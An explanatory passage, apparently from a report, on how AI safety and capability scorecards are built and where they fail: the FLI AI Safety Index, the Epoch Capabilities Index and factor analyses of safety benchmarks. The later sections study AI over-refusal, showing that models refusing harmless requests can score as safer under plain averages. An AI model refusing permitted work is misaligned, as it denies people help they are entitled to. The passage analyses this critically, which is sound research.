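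The tests also don't always cover the same model as the rest of the evidence. For xAI, the Risk Assessment sheet describes Grok 4.1, the fine-tuning indicator covers Grok 4.2, and the benchmark tables cover Grok 4.3.

Because reviewers set their own weights, they can discount benchmark results they distrust. In the Winter edition, one reviewer said to take such results "with a grain of salt", but readers can't tell how much any reviewer discounted them. No benchmark results contributed to Meta's grade of D-. One reviewer cited a jury's $375 million penalty in a case about child safety on Meta's platforms, and that case is only partly about AI.

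### Grading what companies disclose

The five companies that answered the Summer 2026 survey (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai) are also the top five in that edition's ranking. The five that answered the Winter survey were the top five in that edition too. xAI answered in Winter and came fourth, then didn't answer in Summer and fell to seventh. Meta answered only in Summer and rose from sixth to fourth.

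If answering the survey had nothing to do with the score, a split this clean would happen by chance once in 56 times with eight companies and once in 126 times with nine. The two are almost certainly related, for at least three possible reasons. Companies that take safety more seriously may be more willing to answer. Their answers may reveal good practices that reviewers would otherwise miss. Answering also counts directly toward the score, since taking part in the survey is one of the ten indicators in Information Sharing.

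xAI's case suggests that the second reason matters. In Winter, xAI had no public whistleblowing policy, but it described an internal one in the survey, and its Governance score was 1.20, a D. In Summer, without a survey response, it got an F. Governance and Information Sharing together account for at least two fifths of the fall in its overall score. Other evidence also went against xAI, including reports that its chatbot Grok had produced sexualised images of children, so the missing survey can't be the whole explanation. An evaluator could test for this by asking reviewers to grade the same company twice, with and without its answers.

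The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that companies control what they disclose, which makes it hard to tell poor transparency from poor practice. It can't verify companies' claims and assumes that official reports are truthful. It also leaves out some important practices, such as how much companies spend on protecting their model weights from theft, because the evidence is rarely public.

Disclosure also depends on the country. Chinese companies make fewer voluntary commitments, partly because they deal with regulators in other ways. To reduce this bias, the institute gives reviewers a summary of Chinese rules in each domain, but it lets them decide how much credit a company should get for obeying the law.

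The evidence may contain filing errors. The sheet on safety incidents lists survey answers about emergency drills under Alibaba Cloud, which didn't return the survey.

### How much reviewers disagree

The institute keeps individual grades confidential, so outsiders can't measure how closely the reviewers agree. This is a serious gap, because a C could mean that everyone gave a C or that half the panel gave an A and the other half an F.

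In the Winter edition, DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud scored exactly 0.00 on Existential Safety, which is possible only if every reviewer gave them an F. Each letter grade is worth a whole number of tenths, so the grades in a domain must also add up to a whole number of tenths. All eight Current Harms scores are consistent with an average of three grades (2.43 is 7.3 divided by 3, and 1.77 is 5.3 divided by 3). They are also consistent with six or seven reviewers, but not with four or five. The minimum for that edition was three, so a domain grade may have rested on three opinions.

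Reviewers disagreed on some points in their written comments. Some found little to evaluate on whistleblowing at DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral, while others noted that there were also no reports of retaliation. Reviewers also applied some evidence unevenly. The new indicator on military use covers all nine companies, but the report says reviewers explicitly weighed it only for Anthropic.

For a rough idea of the margin of error, suppose that reviewers' grades for the same company have a standard deviation of 0.7, about two steps on the letter scale, and that four reviewers grade each domain independently. The standard error is then 0.35 for a domain and about 0.14 for the overall score. Chance could easily produce the 0.01 gap between Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud, but the 0.65 gap between Anthropic and Google DeepMind would be hard to explain that way. If the same strict reviewer grades several domains,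 overall scores are less certain. The ranking is affected less, because a strict reviewer lowers every company's grade.

Letter grades are more sensitive to small changes. OpenAI's score fell from 2.31 in Winter to 2.28 in Summer, just below the 2.3 cut-off for a C+. In a domain graded by six reviewers, a B instead of a C from one of them would have raised OpenAI's overall score by about 0.03, enough to keep the C+. The Summer report lists OpenAI's grade as a C on its scorecard and a C+ in its results section.

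Even perfect agreement wouldn't show that the grades are right. Axios points out that the Future of Life Institute has long advocated aggressive action against catastrophic AI risk and that several panel members share significant concerns about advanced AI. On the institute's page for the Summer edition, one of them, the machine-learning professor David Krueger, calls companies' lack of progress towards credible safety plans "scandalous". These concerns aren't evidence of bias, since people who study a risk closely may have good reasons to worry about it. But a panel with a wider range of views might grade Existential Safety differently, and only comparing the two panels' grades would show by how much.

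### Comparing editions

The institute keeps most indicators the same so that readers can follow companies over time. For Summer 2026 it kept all 35 from Winter and added two to Current Harms, on safety incidents and military use. The panel changed more, as two of the eight Winter reviewers left and one new reviewer joined.

Six of the eight companies graded in both editions got a lower letter for Risk Assessment in the later one. Anthropic and OpenAI fell from B to C+, and DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud fell from D to F. Only Meta improved. The companies may have become worse at assessing risk, reviewers may have come to expect more as models became more capable, or the change of reviewers may have lowered the average grade. An absolute standard should rule out the last two explanations, but the grading sheets are too loosely worded to guarantee that. The institute could test for both by having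 the current panel regrade a few companies on the old evidence.

An overall score can also hide such changes. Anthropic's overall score barely moved, from 2.67 to 2.66, because gains in other domains made up for its lower grade in Risk Assessment.

### Why grade this way

In its two-page summary, the Future of Life Institute says that competition may reward profit over safety. It wants to counter that by making companies' practices visible and comparable, which puts their reputations at stake. It lets reviewers choose their own weights so they can emphasise what they consider most critical, but acknowledges that this conflicts with consistency between reviewers.

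Some design choices make more sense for an index meant to put pressure on companies than for one meant to measure safety. Companies get credit for answering the survey, which encourages them to respond but is weak evidence of how safe their models are. Another indicator records whether a company has endorsed the institute's own 2025 statement, which calls for a ban on superintelligence until there is scientific consensus that it is safe. A company can therefore lose credit solely for disagreeing with the institute's policy.

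Some evidence suggests that the pressure works. The institute's chair, Max Tegmark, told Axios that companies showed little interest in the survey at first and that it now influences their internal discussions. This is his own account, and more survey responses don't necessarily mean safer practices.

### Other company scorecards

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, from Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models, measures only how much developers disclose about their models, a factor that distorts the AI Safety Index. It adds up yes-or-no indicators, so readers have no letter grades to interpret and can check each answer against a company's documents. The drawback is that every "yes" counts the same, so a developer earns the point for publishing test results whether they are alarming or reassuring.

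SaferAI, a non-profit that works on AI risk management, rates companies' published safety frameworks. The Future of Life Institute uses SaferAI's indicators and evidence for the Safety Frameworks domain of its AI Safety Index, so the two sets of ratings are not independent, but the institute's reviewers do their own scoring. If the reviewers and SaferAI ranked the same frameworks very differently on the same evidence, at least one of them would probably be unreliable, or they would be weighting the indicators differently.

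When scorecards measure different things, disagreement between them is much weaker evidence of error. In the AI Safety Index's Winter edition, Meta came fourth on Safety Frameworks and last on Information Sharing. In the Summer edition, Meta and xAI did better than Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud on Safety Frameworks but worse on Current Harms. A scorecard for published policies could therefore rank Meta and xAI above the other two while a scorecard for harm ranked them below, and both could be right.

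## Estimating one scale from many benchmarks: the Epoch Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from Epoch AI, treats every benchmark score as evidence about one hidden quantity, a model's general capability, and estimates that quantity with a statistical fit. HELM Safety, the Risk Index and the AI Safety Index instead rely on weights that somebody chose. The ECI can include models that were tested on different benchmarks. It doesn't measure safety, but a publisher could combine safety scores in the same way if the scores met the method's assumptions.

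### Capability, difficulty and slope

The method comes from *item response theory*, which educational testers developed to compare students who had sat different exams. Land and Bikel fitted its curves to single questions to find wrong answer keys. The ECI applies the same kind of curve to whole benchmarks, because question-by-question results don't exist for many of them. The expected score of model *m* on benchmark *b* is

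$$\text{expected score} = \sigma\big(\alpha_b(C_m - D_b)\big) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\alpha_b(C_m-D_b)}}$$

Here $C_m$ is the model's capability, the number that appears on the leaderboard. The benchmark's difficulty, $D_b$, is the capability at which a model should score 50%. The slope, $\alpha_b$, determines how quickly the expected score rises as capability passes that point.

An example in Epoch AI's *Methodology* uses two benchmarks with the same difficulty, 145.4. WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems, has a slope of 0.08, and ARC-AGI, a set of abstract visual puzzles, has a slope of 0.21. A model at 150 is 4.6 points above that difficulty. Multiplying 4.6 by each slope gives 0.37 and 0.97, which the curve converts to expected scores of 59% on WeirdML and 72% on ARC-AGI.

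| Model's ECI | Expected score on WeirdML | Expected score on ARC-AGI |
|---|---|---|
| 140 | 39% | 25% |
| 145 | 49% | 48% |
| 150 | 59% | 72% |

A model needs about 35 more ECI points to go from 20% to 80% on WeirdML, but only about 13 to do the same on ARC-AGI. ARC-AGI is therefore better at separating models near its difficulty level, while WeirdML stays useful over a wider range. A benchmark that mixes easy and hard tasks tends to have a shallow slope, because models pass its tasks a few at a time as they improve.

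The curve also shows that scores measure capability less precisely as a benchmark saturates. One more ECI point raises a model's expected ARC-AGI score by about 5 percentage points when that score is 50%, but by only 1 when it is 95%. An error of one percentage point in the measured score therefore shifts the capability estimate by about 0.2 ECI points in the middle of the curve and by a full point near the top.

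### Linking models that took different tests

Suppose three invented models have the scores below, and both benchmarks have a slope of 0.1.

| Model | Easy benchmark | Hard benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| P | 73% | not tested |
| Q | not tested | 50% |
| R | 90% | 27% |

Solving the formula for capability turns a score *p* into a distance from the benchmark's difficulty:

$$C_m - D_b = \frac{1}{\alpha_b}\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

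Model R is 22 points above the easy benchmark's difficulty and 10 points below the hard one's, so the two difficulties are 32 points apart. P is 10 points above the easy benchmark's difficulty, and Q is at the hard one's. Q is therefore 22 points ahead of P, although the two models have no benchmark in common.

The answer depends on the slopes. If the hard benchmark's slope is 0.2, R is only 5 points below that benchmark's difficulty, and Q's lead over P shrinks to 17 points. Another model that took both tests could help settle the slope. Suppose model S scores 80% on the easy benchmark, which puts it 8 points behind R. It should then score about 14% on the hard benchmark if the slope is 0.1 and about 7% if it is 0.2. But S's position depends on the easy benchmark's slope, which the tester has to estimate from the same scores. The fit therefore estimates the capabilities, difficulties and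 slopes together, choosing the values that come closest to matching all the scores.

Even perfect data would not determine the scale's zero point or the size of its unit. Adding 100 to every capability and difficulty leaves every expected score unchanged, and so does doubling all the capabilities and difficulties while halving all the slopes. Epoch AI therefore fixes the scale by assigning 130 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 150 to GPT-5, much as the Celsius scale assigns values to the freezing and boiling points of water.

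Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) published the basis for the method in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. They fitted 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, which is about 19% of the possible combinations, or an average of about seven scores per model. Google DeepMind funded the paper and some DeepMind researchers are co-authors, but Epoch AI's *Overview* describes the ECI as an independent product, with public code.

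### The current fit

By September 2026, the ECI covered 264 models and 59 benchmarks. Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* describes two adjustments to scores before the fit. The guessing score becomes zero on tests where guessing earns points, and the highest achievable score becomes one on tests with known errors. For example, an early version of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, had errors in 43% of the questions in its lower tiers, so a raw score of 40% there becomes about 70%.

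Epoch AI switched to a Bayesian fit in a report that its *Alexander Barry* staff page dates to 4 November 2026. A Bayesian fit starts with a range of possible values for each unknown and uses the data to work out which are plausible. The software draws thousands of complete sets of capabilities, difficulties and slopes, and sets that match the scores well come up more often. A model's ECI is its average capability across the draws, and its 90% interval runs from the 5th to the 95th percentile.

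The fit also needs an assumption about how far real scores stray from expected ones. Epoch AI uses a beta distribution, which, like a benchmark score, stays between 0 and 1. If the expected score is μ, the standard deviation is

$$2\sigma_b\sqrt{\mu(1-\mu)}$$

where $\sigma_b$ is the typical scatter on benchmark *b* when the expected score is 50%. With $\sigma_b = 0.10$, the standard deviation is 10 percentage points in the middle of the range but only 4.4 when the expected score is 95%. Since the fit estimates $\sigma_b$ for each benchmark, a noisy benchmark has less influence on the result.

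A model needs at least four scores between 10% and 90% to qualify. If a model scores 99% on every test, its capability is above a certain level, but it is hard to estimate how far above.

The main changes from the 2025 paper are as follows.

| | Ho and colleagues | Current index |
|---|---|---|
| Models included | at least four benchmark scores | at least four scores between 10% and 90% |
| Measure of misfit | squared error, the same at every score level | beta likelihood, with less scatter near 0 and 1 |
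| Noise | no separate noise level for each benchmark | a separate noise level for each benchmark |
| Assumptions about the unknowns | a small penalty that pulls estimates towards zero | wide, flat ranges for capability and difficulty; slopes always positive |
| Error bars | how far an estimate must move to raise the misfit by 5% | 90% intervals from the draws |
| Fixed points | one benchmark, WinoGrande | two models |

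The two fixed models predate the Bayesian fit. Epoch AI says it switched to get better-justified uncertainty and to compare models directly. Before the switch, it put OpenAI's o1 at 142.7, with an interval of 140.9 to 143.7, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro at 144.6, with an interval of 142.6 to 147.3. The overlap between these intervals isn't enough to tell how likely it is that Gemini is really ahead. With the Bayesian fit, anyone can estimate that probability by counting the share of draws in which Gemini scores higher.

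Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 have no intervals because their scores are fixed to define the scale. Every other model's interval describes its position relative to these two.

### How well one number fits

If general capability were a poor summary of the benchmark scores, the formula would reproduce them badly. Ho and colleagues compared fitted and actual scores and found an average R² (the share of variation that the formula accounts for) of 0.71 on benchmarks with more than 25 scores and 0.81 on those with more than 40. The formula was fitted to these same scores, so the figures probably overstate how well it would predict new ones.

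On SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing bugs in real software, Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than the formula predicted and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. On GeoBench, which uses images, Gemini models did better than predicted and several Claude models did worse. Ho and colleagues read this pattern as weak evidence that Anthropic and Google have different priorities.

Benchmarks also tend to rank models in similar orders. Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks. The median correlation between the ECI and individual benchmarks was 0.90, with a range of 0.46 to 0.96, but some of that agreement is automatic because the benchmarks are inputs to the ECI. A wide spread of release dates also inflates the correlations. Almost any test ranks models made years apart in the same order, so benchmarks whose results span several years will agree well with each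 other.

The best outside check used time horizons measured by METR, a research organisation. A model's *time horizon* is the length of task, in human working time, that it can complete at a given success rate. Ho and colleagues fitted a straight line between capability and the logarithm of the time horizon for about 60% of the models METR had measured, then used it to predict the time horizons of the other 40%, with an R² of 0.85. Using scores on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, instead of capability gave an R² of 0.75. The median R² was 0.62 across the 18 benchmarks, out of 38, that had enough models in common with METR's data.

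Combining benchmarks therefore seems to help, but the samples were small. Six individual benchmarks did better than the combined estimate, including FrontierMath with an R² of 0.97. None of the six covered more than 13 models, about half as many as the combined estimate, so the test set can have included only around ten models even for the figure of 0.85. Capability and time horizons also both rise with release date, so a stricter test would be whether the ECI predicts which of several models from the same few months has the longest time horizon.

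The capability estimates roughly agree with METR's figures on when progress sped up. Ho and colleagues found that leading models improved 1.95 times as fast after April 2024 as before. METR's data suggest a speed-up of about 1.75 times in the same year. But when Ho and colleagues ran their detection method on simulated data with no speed-up, it still reported one 38% of the time on average.

METR's time horizons have since become one of the index's 59 inputs, according to Epoch AI. They give the index more evidence about long tasks, but agreement with METR is no longer an independent check on it.

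### The Claude dimension

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* applies principal component analysis to the data behind the ECI to see what a single number misses. The technique finds the combination of benchmark scores that varies most, then a second combination that accounts for most of the remaining variation. The first combination, or component, accounts for about half the variation and gives every listed benchmark a positive weight of similar size, so it looks like general capability.

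The next component gives positive weights to tests of long tasks on a computer and negative weights to tests of vision and hard mathematics. The five highest-scoring models on it are all Claude models, and the five lowest are all from OpenAI, hence the name "Claudiness". The component was only borderline significant when Epoch AI compared it with components from random data of the same shape. Epoch AI also had to fill in missing scores from the results of similar models, which can strengthen patterns already present in the existing scores.

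There are two explanations for why one component dominates. On what Epoch AI calls the "deep" view, one ability might govern performance on tasks that look unrelated. On the "contingent" view, models have many separate abilities, and scores rise together because developers work on all of them at once. Benchmark scores look much the same under either view. Epoch AI takes the Claude dimension as slight evidence for the contingent view, since Anthropic's focus on programming did not also make its models exceptional at mathematics.

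If the deep view is right, benchmark scores have the common cause that the ECI needs to be a reflective measure. Under the contingent view, the ECI is a good summary of models whose developers pursue similar goals, but it could be badly misleading about a model from a developer with unusual goals.

### Separate indices for mathematics, software and cyber

Epoch AI also publishes indices for mathematics and software, which it describes in *Domain-specific ECI*. These indices keep the benchmark difficulties and slopes from the general fit and re-estimate only each model's capability, using benchmarks from the relevant field. A model needs results on at least two of those benchmarks. The re-estimation still uses the older least-squares method.

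A model with a mathematics score of 160 does as well on mathematics benchmarks as a typical model with a general ECI of 160. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had a general score of 166, with 170 for mathematics and 164 for software, according to Epoch AI. Claude Fable 5.1 scored lower overall, at 164, but higher on software, at 167. Epoch AI estimates that the leading general score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. At that pace, GPT-6 Astra's six-point gap between mathematics and software equals about five months of progress.

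In most generations, Claude models have scored higher on software and lower on mathematics than their general ECI suggests. Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) reports that the mathematics gap may be closing, because it was no more than one point for Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7.

Epoch AI scales each of these indices to rise at the same overall pace as the general index. Only differences between models are therefore meaningful, and the indices can't show whether AI is improving faster at mathematics than at programming.

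The general index contains almost no cybersecurity tests, so Epoch AI builds the cyber index differently. It adds 34 such tests, refits everything by least squares, and then estimates each model's cyber capability. A model with few results on other tests can therefore have a cyber score but no general score.

### Four abilities instead of one

If every benchmark's slope is positive, a model with a higher ECI than another also has a higher expected score on every benchmark. A single scale of this kind can't fit both people and many models. Most people do very well on ARC-AGI's puzzles and little better than chance on graduate-level science questions, while many models do the opposite.

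In 2026, researchers outside Epoch AI refitted an expanded set of benchmarks, estimating four abilities for each test-taker. The test-takers included human groups ranging from average people to committees of experts. Each benchmark has its own weighting of the four abilities, and strength in one can make up for weakness in another. The abilities roughly matched abstract puzzles, scientific knowledge, long practical tasks, and older question-answering tests. The leading models ranked above every human group on scientific knowledge but below most of them on abstract puzzles.

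The four-ability version predicted left-out scores much better than a single scale did. But that comparison included the human groups and the tests that people find easy, so it doesn't show that four numbers are needed to compare AI models with one another.

Estimating more abilities also requires more data. The researchers had scores for only 6% of the combinations of test-takers and benchmarks, and repeated runs of the fit at first produced different sets of abilities. The runs agreed only after the researchers assumed that experts are at least as good as average people at everything and that each new release in a model family probably improves on the last. Even then, four runs out of ten placed the human groups differently on practical tasks. People seemed to be ahead of the best models on the older tests, but only because nobody had run those tests on recent models.

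Ho and colleagues accept that capability isn't really one number, but they treated it as one to see whether this simplest version was informative. Epoch AI's *FAQ* likewise notes that a highly specialised model may have a low ECI and still be very good in its field.

### What the ECI inherits from its data

Developers can leave out their bad results. Epoch AI acknowledges this problem and relies on its own tests and independently run leaderboards, which report results however they turn out. In the September 2026 list, 14 of the 59 benchmarks use scores from developers, and nearly all of those are older tests, so selective reporting is more likely to distort older models' scores than the latest models' scores.

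When a model is tested on the same benchmark at several settings, such as different amounts of thinking time, Epoch AI keeps the highest score to capture the upper end of what the model can do. But the highest of several noisy scores is usually partly luck. If five settings are equally good and results vary with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points, the best score will be about 2.3 points too high on average. Models with more test runs gain more from this, and the highest-scoring setting can differ between benchmarks.

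Developers can also tune models to well-known tests, which Epoch AI agrees makes the ECI overestimate capability. It cites some evidence that developers of open-weight models do this more aggressively. If so, these models are further behind proprietary ones than the index shows. Tuning to a single benchmark may show up in the fit, because that score will stand out from the model's others, but tuning to all of them looks the same as higher capability.

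A model's ECI can change even if nobody retests it, because every estimate depends on the whole dataset. In the earlier example, suppose model R's training data included some of the easy benchmark's questions, and R would have scored 80% instead of 90% without them. Correcting R's score lowers the hard benchmark's estimated difficulty by 8 points and cuts Q's lead over P from 22 points to 14, although neither P's nor Q's results have changed. Epoch AI warns that values may shift slightly as new results come in. Artificial Analysis avoids such shifts in its Elo component by freezing ratings, but this also preserves any errors they had when frozen.

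The ECI still depends on judgement, even though it has no table of weights. The choice of benchmarks affects the result, as it does in an equally weighted index. Ho and colleagues point out that splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would roughly double its weight.

According to Epoch AI, a 10-point gain should in theory be equally impressive anywhere on the scale. That holds only if the S-shaped curve is the right one. Stretching the upper half of the scale and bending the benchmarks' curves to match would produce exactly the same expected scores. This wouldn't change the rankings, but a claim that progress has doubled in speed might no longer hold.

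### What a safety version would need

An ECI-style safety index would need many models with overlapping results. In 2024, HELM Safety found 17 current public results, which could have given at most four models the four scores each would need. Leaderboards that run every test on every model have largely solved the lack of overlap, but not saturation. The ECI requires four scores below 90% for each model. Three of the models in the Summer 2026 AI Safety Index averaged 0.96 or more on HELM Safety, so few of their component scores can be that low. A safety version would therefore need harder tests, such as strong jailbreak attacks. It would also need to use the same judge for every model on a given benchmark, since a stricter judge makes the benchmark harder.

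Its components would also have to rise with the same trait. In FORTRESS, Claude 3.5 Sonnet was much less risky than Gemini 2.5 Pro but refused far more harmless requests. A single scale with positive slopes has to put one of the two models ahead on both tests.

To see what such a scale would do, suppose that a model refuses a share σ(*d* + *r*) of harmful requests and answers a share σ(*d* − *r*) of harmless ones, where *d* is its ability to tell the two apart and *r* is its inclination to refuse.

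| Invented model | *d* | *r* | Refuses harmful requests | Answers harmless requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 2 | 1 | 95% | 73% |
| Balanced | 2 | 0 | 88% | 88% |
| Permissive | 2 | −1 | 73% | 95% |

A single scale with positive slopes would place all three models close together and treat the differences as noise. That would be about right as a measure of *d*, but a buyer worried about misuse would not learn that the permissive model complies with 27% of harmful requests and the cautious one with 5%.

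Allowing negative slopes could make things worse. If models differ more in their tendency to refuse than in their ability to tell requests apart, the fitted trait would be *r*, and a model that refused everything would be at one end of the scale. Calling that end "safe" would reward over-refusal. The main trait in the data could also be general capability. The next section covers research that examined this possibility with item response models of safety prompts.

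Estimating *d* and *r* separately would describe these models properly if there are enough overlapping results to distinguish the two. The publisher would then have two numbers for each model and would need to choose how to weight them before publishing a single safety score.

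## How many traits eight safety benchmarks measure

In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) ran 192 chat models on eight safety benchmarks totaling 5,255 items and compared how the benchmarks ranked them. Some pairs of benchmarks ranked the models similarly, but others ranked them in nearly opposite orders. If a single safety trait produced all the scores, every benchmark would rank the models in much the same way.

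Renascence's *AI Safety Benchmarks Flawed, UK Security Institute Finds* (2026) credits the study by Fonseca Rivera and colleagues to the UK AI Security Institute, a government research organisation. Two of the study's four authors work there and the other two are independent, but the institute's website lists the paper among its own research.

### The data

The team collected one response from each model to each item and scored it with the judge that the benchmark's builders prescribe. It then dropped items with no valid verdicts and items on which every model got the same verdict, leaving 5,067 items.

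| Benchmark | What it tests | Judge | Items kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | refusing harmful requests | language model | 296 |
| SORRY-Bench | refusing harmful requests | fine-tuned language model | 438 |
| Adversarial Humanities Benchmark (AHB) | refusing harmful requests | language model | 676 |
| OR-Bench-Hard | answering harmless requests that look harmful | language model | 1,318 |
| TruthfulQA | truthful answers | text-similarity program | 817 |
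| Do-Not-Answer | refusing harmful requests | classifier | 802 |
| AdvBench | refusing harmful requests | string matching | 520 |
| Health-ORSC | harm that depends on context | string matching | 200 |

For each benchmark, the team fitted the item response formula from the previous section to the verdicts on individual items, which gave each model one estimated ability per benchmark. Only 134 models had a valid verdict on every item, so the comparison between benchmarks uses those models' eight estimated abilities.

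### Factor analysis

*Factor analysis* tries to explain the correlations among many measurements with a few unobserved quantities, called factors. It extends the reflective model from the first section to several traits. Model *i*'s ability on benchmark *p*, in standardised units, is

$$y_{pi} = \lambda_{p1}\eta_{1i} + \lambda_{p2}\eta_{2i} + \dots + \varepsilon_{pi}$$

Each η is now a separate factor, each λ is called a *loading*, and ε also covers anything peculiar to the one benchmark.

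With a single factor, the correlation between two benchmarks should equal the product of their loadings. Loadings of 0.9 and 0.8 imply a correlation of 0.72, and loadings of 0.9 and −0.8 imply −0.72. One factor can therefore account for benchmarks that reward opposite behaviour, but not for two benchmarks that correlate strongly with each other and not with the rest, because their loadings would have to be both large and close to zero.

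One factor explained 47% of the variance between models, two explained 69% and three explained 77%. Adding factors always raises this share, so Fonseca Rivera and colleagues also used two measures of fit. The *root mean square error of approximation* (RMSEA) measures how far the correlations implied by the factors are from the observed ones, adjusted for the complexity of the factor model. A value below 0.06 is conventionally considered a close fit, and the one-factor model's value was 0.32. The *comparative fit index* (CFI) measures the improvement over a baseline that treats the benchmarks as unrelated, and the usual minimum is 0.95. Two factors reached 0.88 and three reached 0.97.

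The team also used *parallel analysis*, which keeps a factor only if it accounts for more variation than the factor of the same rank does in nearly all of a set of random datasets. Three factors passed this test against 1,000 random datasets, and a fourth did not.

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues named the three factors as follows:

- *Refusal strictness* has HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and AHB at one end and OR-Bench-Hard at the other. HarmBench and SORRY-Bench have a correlation of 0.89 with each other, but their correlations with OR-Bench-Hard are between −0.67 and −0.77.
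- *Truthfulness* combines TruthfulQA and Do-Not-Answer, which have a correlation of 0.52. This factor is almost unrelated to refusal strictness (0.01).
- *Contextual harm* combines AdvBench and Health-ORSC, which have a correlation of 0.58. Models that are high on this factor tend to be high on refusal strictness too (0.65).

### The over-refusal trade-off

Models that refuse more harmful requests also tend to refuse more harmless ones. According to *PowerBench* (2026), XSTest and OR-Bench had already found this pattern with their own tests, so it doesn't depend on one study's choice of models.

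The size of the correlation says something about how models differ. In the previous section's formula, a model refuses a share σ(*d* + *r*) of harmful requests and answers a share σ(*d* − *r*) of harmless ones, where *d* is its ability to tell them apart and *r* is its inclination to refuse. If *d* and *r* vary independently between models, the correlation between the two abilities is

$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(d)-\mathrm{Var}(r)}{\mathrm{Var}(d)+\mathrm{Var}(r)}$$

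For this to equal −0.67, the variance of *r* must be about five times that of *d*, and for −0.77, nearly eight times. If this simple formula is roughly right, these models differ much more in how readily they refuse than in how well they recognise harm.

The trade-off is only a tendency. Correlations of this size leave about half of the variance in OR-Bench-Hard ability unexplained, so some models could beat others on both kinds of request. The correlations also come from comparing different models, so they don't show that training one model to refuse more harmful requests must make it worse on harmless ones.

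### What a plain average rewards

Five of the eight benchmarks give points for refusing harmful requests, while only OR-Bench-Hard directly gives points for answering harmless ones. Suppose a developer makes a model more inclined to refuse everything. Its scores on the five refusal tests each rise by 10 points, its OR-Bench-Hard score falls by 30, and the other two scores stay the same. The plain average of the eight changes by

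$$\frac{5 \times 10 - 30}{8} = 2.5 \text{ points}$$

The model looks safer, although it now refuses another 30% of the harmless requests. The average would fall only if the model lost more than 50 points on OR-Bench-Hard.

A publisher could average the five refusal tests into one component. A point of refusal would then count as much as a point of over-refusal, which is still a value judgement. The Safety Index from Artificial Analysis, which includes a version of OR-Bench, gives refusals more weight.

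Fonseca Rivera and colleagues also reversed the scoring of OR-Bench-Hard so that it gives points for refusing. This raised the average correlation among HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and OR-Bench-Hard from −0.18 to 0.78. It also made the combined score easier to estimate from a few items. With 25 well-chosen items, the correlation with the full ranking rose from 0.79 to 0.96.

The reversed score measures a single trait much better, but that trait is strictness, which few buyers would want to reward for its own sake. The unreversed average rewards both kinds of good behaviour, but it only makes sense as a formative index, because models that do well on some components tend to do worse on others. The average correlation among all eight unreversed benchmarks is only 0.10.

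### Two factors or three

There is strong evidence that the benchmarks measure more than one trait, but weaker evidence that they measure exactly three. A version of parallel analysis based on principal components keeps only two factors, and RMSEA doesn't indicate a close fit for any number of factors Fonseca Rivera and colleagues tried. They treat "at least two" as their robust conclusion.

They also fitted statistical models with one to four traits directly to the individual items, without first estimating an ability for each benchmark. Adding a second trait greatly improved predictions for AI models left out of the fit. A third trait improved them by less than half as much as the second had, and a fourth by about a sixth as much. The *Bayesian information criterion*, which penalises extra parameters, was best with two traits.

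A three-factor model of this kind can also fit eight benchmarks easily, because it has 21 free values to explain only 28 correlations. The truthfulness and contextual harm factors each depend mainly on two benchmarks, so it is hard to tell whether each factor reflects a general trait or something else the two benchmarks share.

AdvBench and Health-ORSC are the only two of the eight benchmarks scored by string matching, which looks for stock refusal phrases in a model's response. Some models refuse in such phrases, while others change the subject or offer something safer. The first kind would score higher on both tests, whatever the requests were about. Psychologists call this *method variance*, and it could produce a "contextual harm" factor even if no such trait existed.

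The other groups also differ by type of judge. All four benchmarks on refusal strictness use language models as judges, and neither of the two on truthfulness does. This could be a coincidence, and the earlier findings from XSTest and OR-Bench make it unlikely that judges alone account for the over-refusal trade-off. But Fonseca Rivera and colleagues did not test whether scoring methods explain the groups. Rescoring the AdvBench responses with HarmBench's judge would be a simple check. If AdvBench then grouped with HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, the contextual-harm factor would mostly reflect string matching.

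The factor names are also interpretations. The study classes both Do-Not-Answer and AdvBench as tests of refusing harmful requests, yet Do-Not-Answer helps define the truthfulness factor and AdvBench helps define the contextual harm factor. In a blog post also called *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, the team says it "eyeballed" the names carefully and that they need more validation.

The groups aren't entirely separate either. AHB and TruthfulQA have a correlation of −0.56, although refusal strictness and truthfulness are almost unrelated. If each benchmark depended only on its own factor, this correlation would be close to zero, so at least one of them must also depend on something else.

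Finally, the result describes a particular set of 192 models. Thirty-six are Qwen models from Alibaba, and many others are closely related to each other, so the set provides less independent evidence than 192 unrelated models would. Only three Anthropic models had results on all eight benchmarks.

### Safety and general ability

None of the eight benchmarks tests general ability, so the study can't show how much of each factor reflects it. *BenchMIRT*, a method released in September 2026 by the non-profit research institute Ai2, addresses this more directly. Ai2 fitted an item response model with several traits to results from 100 models on more than 34,000 questions. The questions came from ten safety benchmarks and six reasoning benchmarks, but the fit didn't use those labels.

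Ai2 found two main dimensions, which it identifies as safety and general reasoning, and found both again when it repeated the analysis. Scores on most tests of jailbreaks and harmful requests tracked the safety dimension, which is good evidence that refusing harmful requests is not just a by-product of greater capability.

Scores on some tests that publishers count as safety benchmarks correlated with reasoning ability instead. One was BBQ, the multiple-choice test of social bias. Its questions require a model to keep track of who did what, so a low score may partly reflect poor reading comprehension. BBQ makes up a fifth of the HELM Safety headline score.

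Scores on WMDP, a test of dangerous knowledge in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, also correlated with reasoning, but negatively. Models get credit for not providing the dangerous knowledge, so those with weaker reasoning tend to score as safer. That may be reasonable for measuring how much harm a model could help with, but the score is weak evidence of whether the model would refuse.

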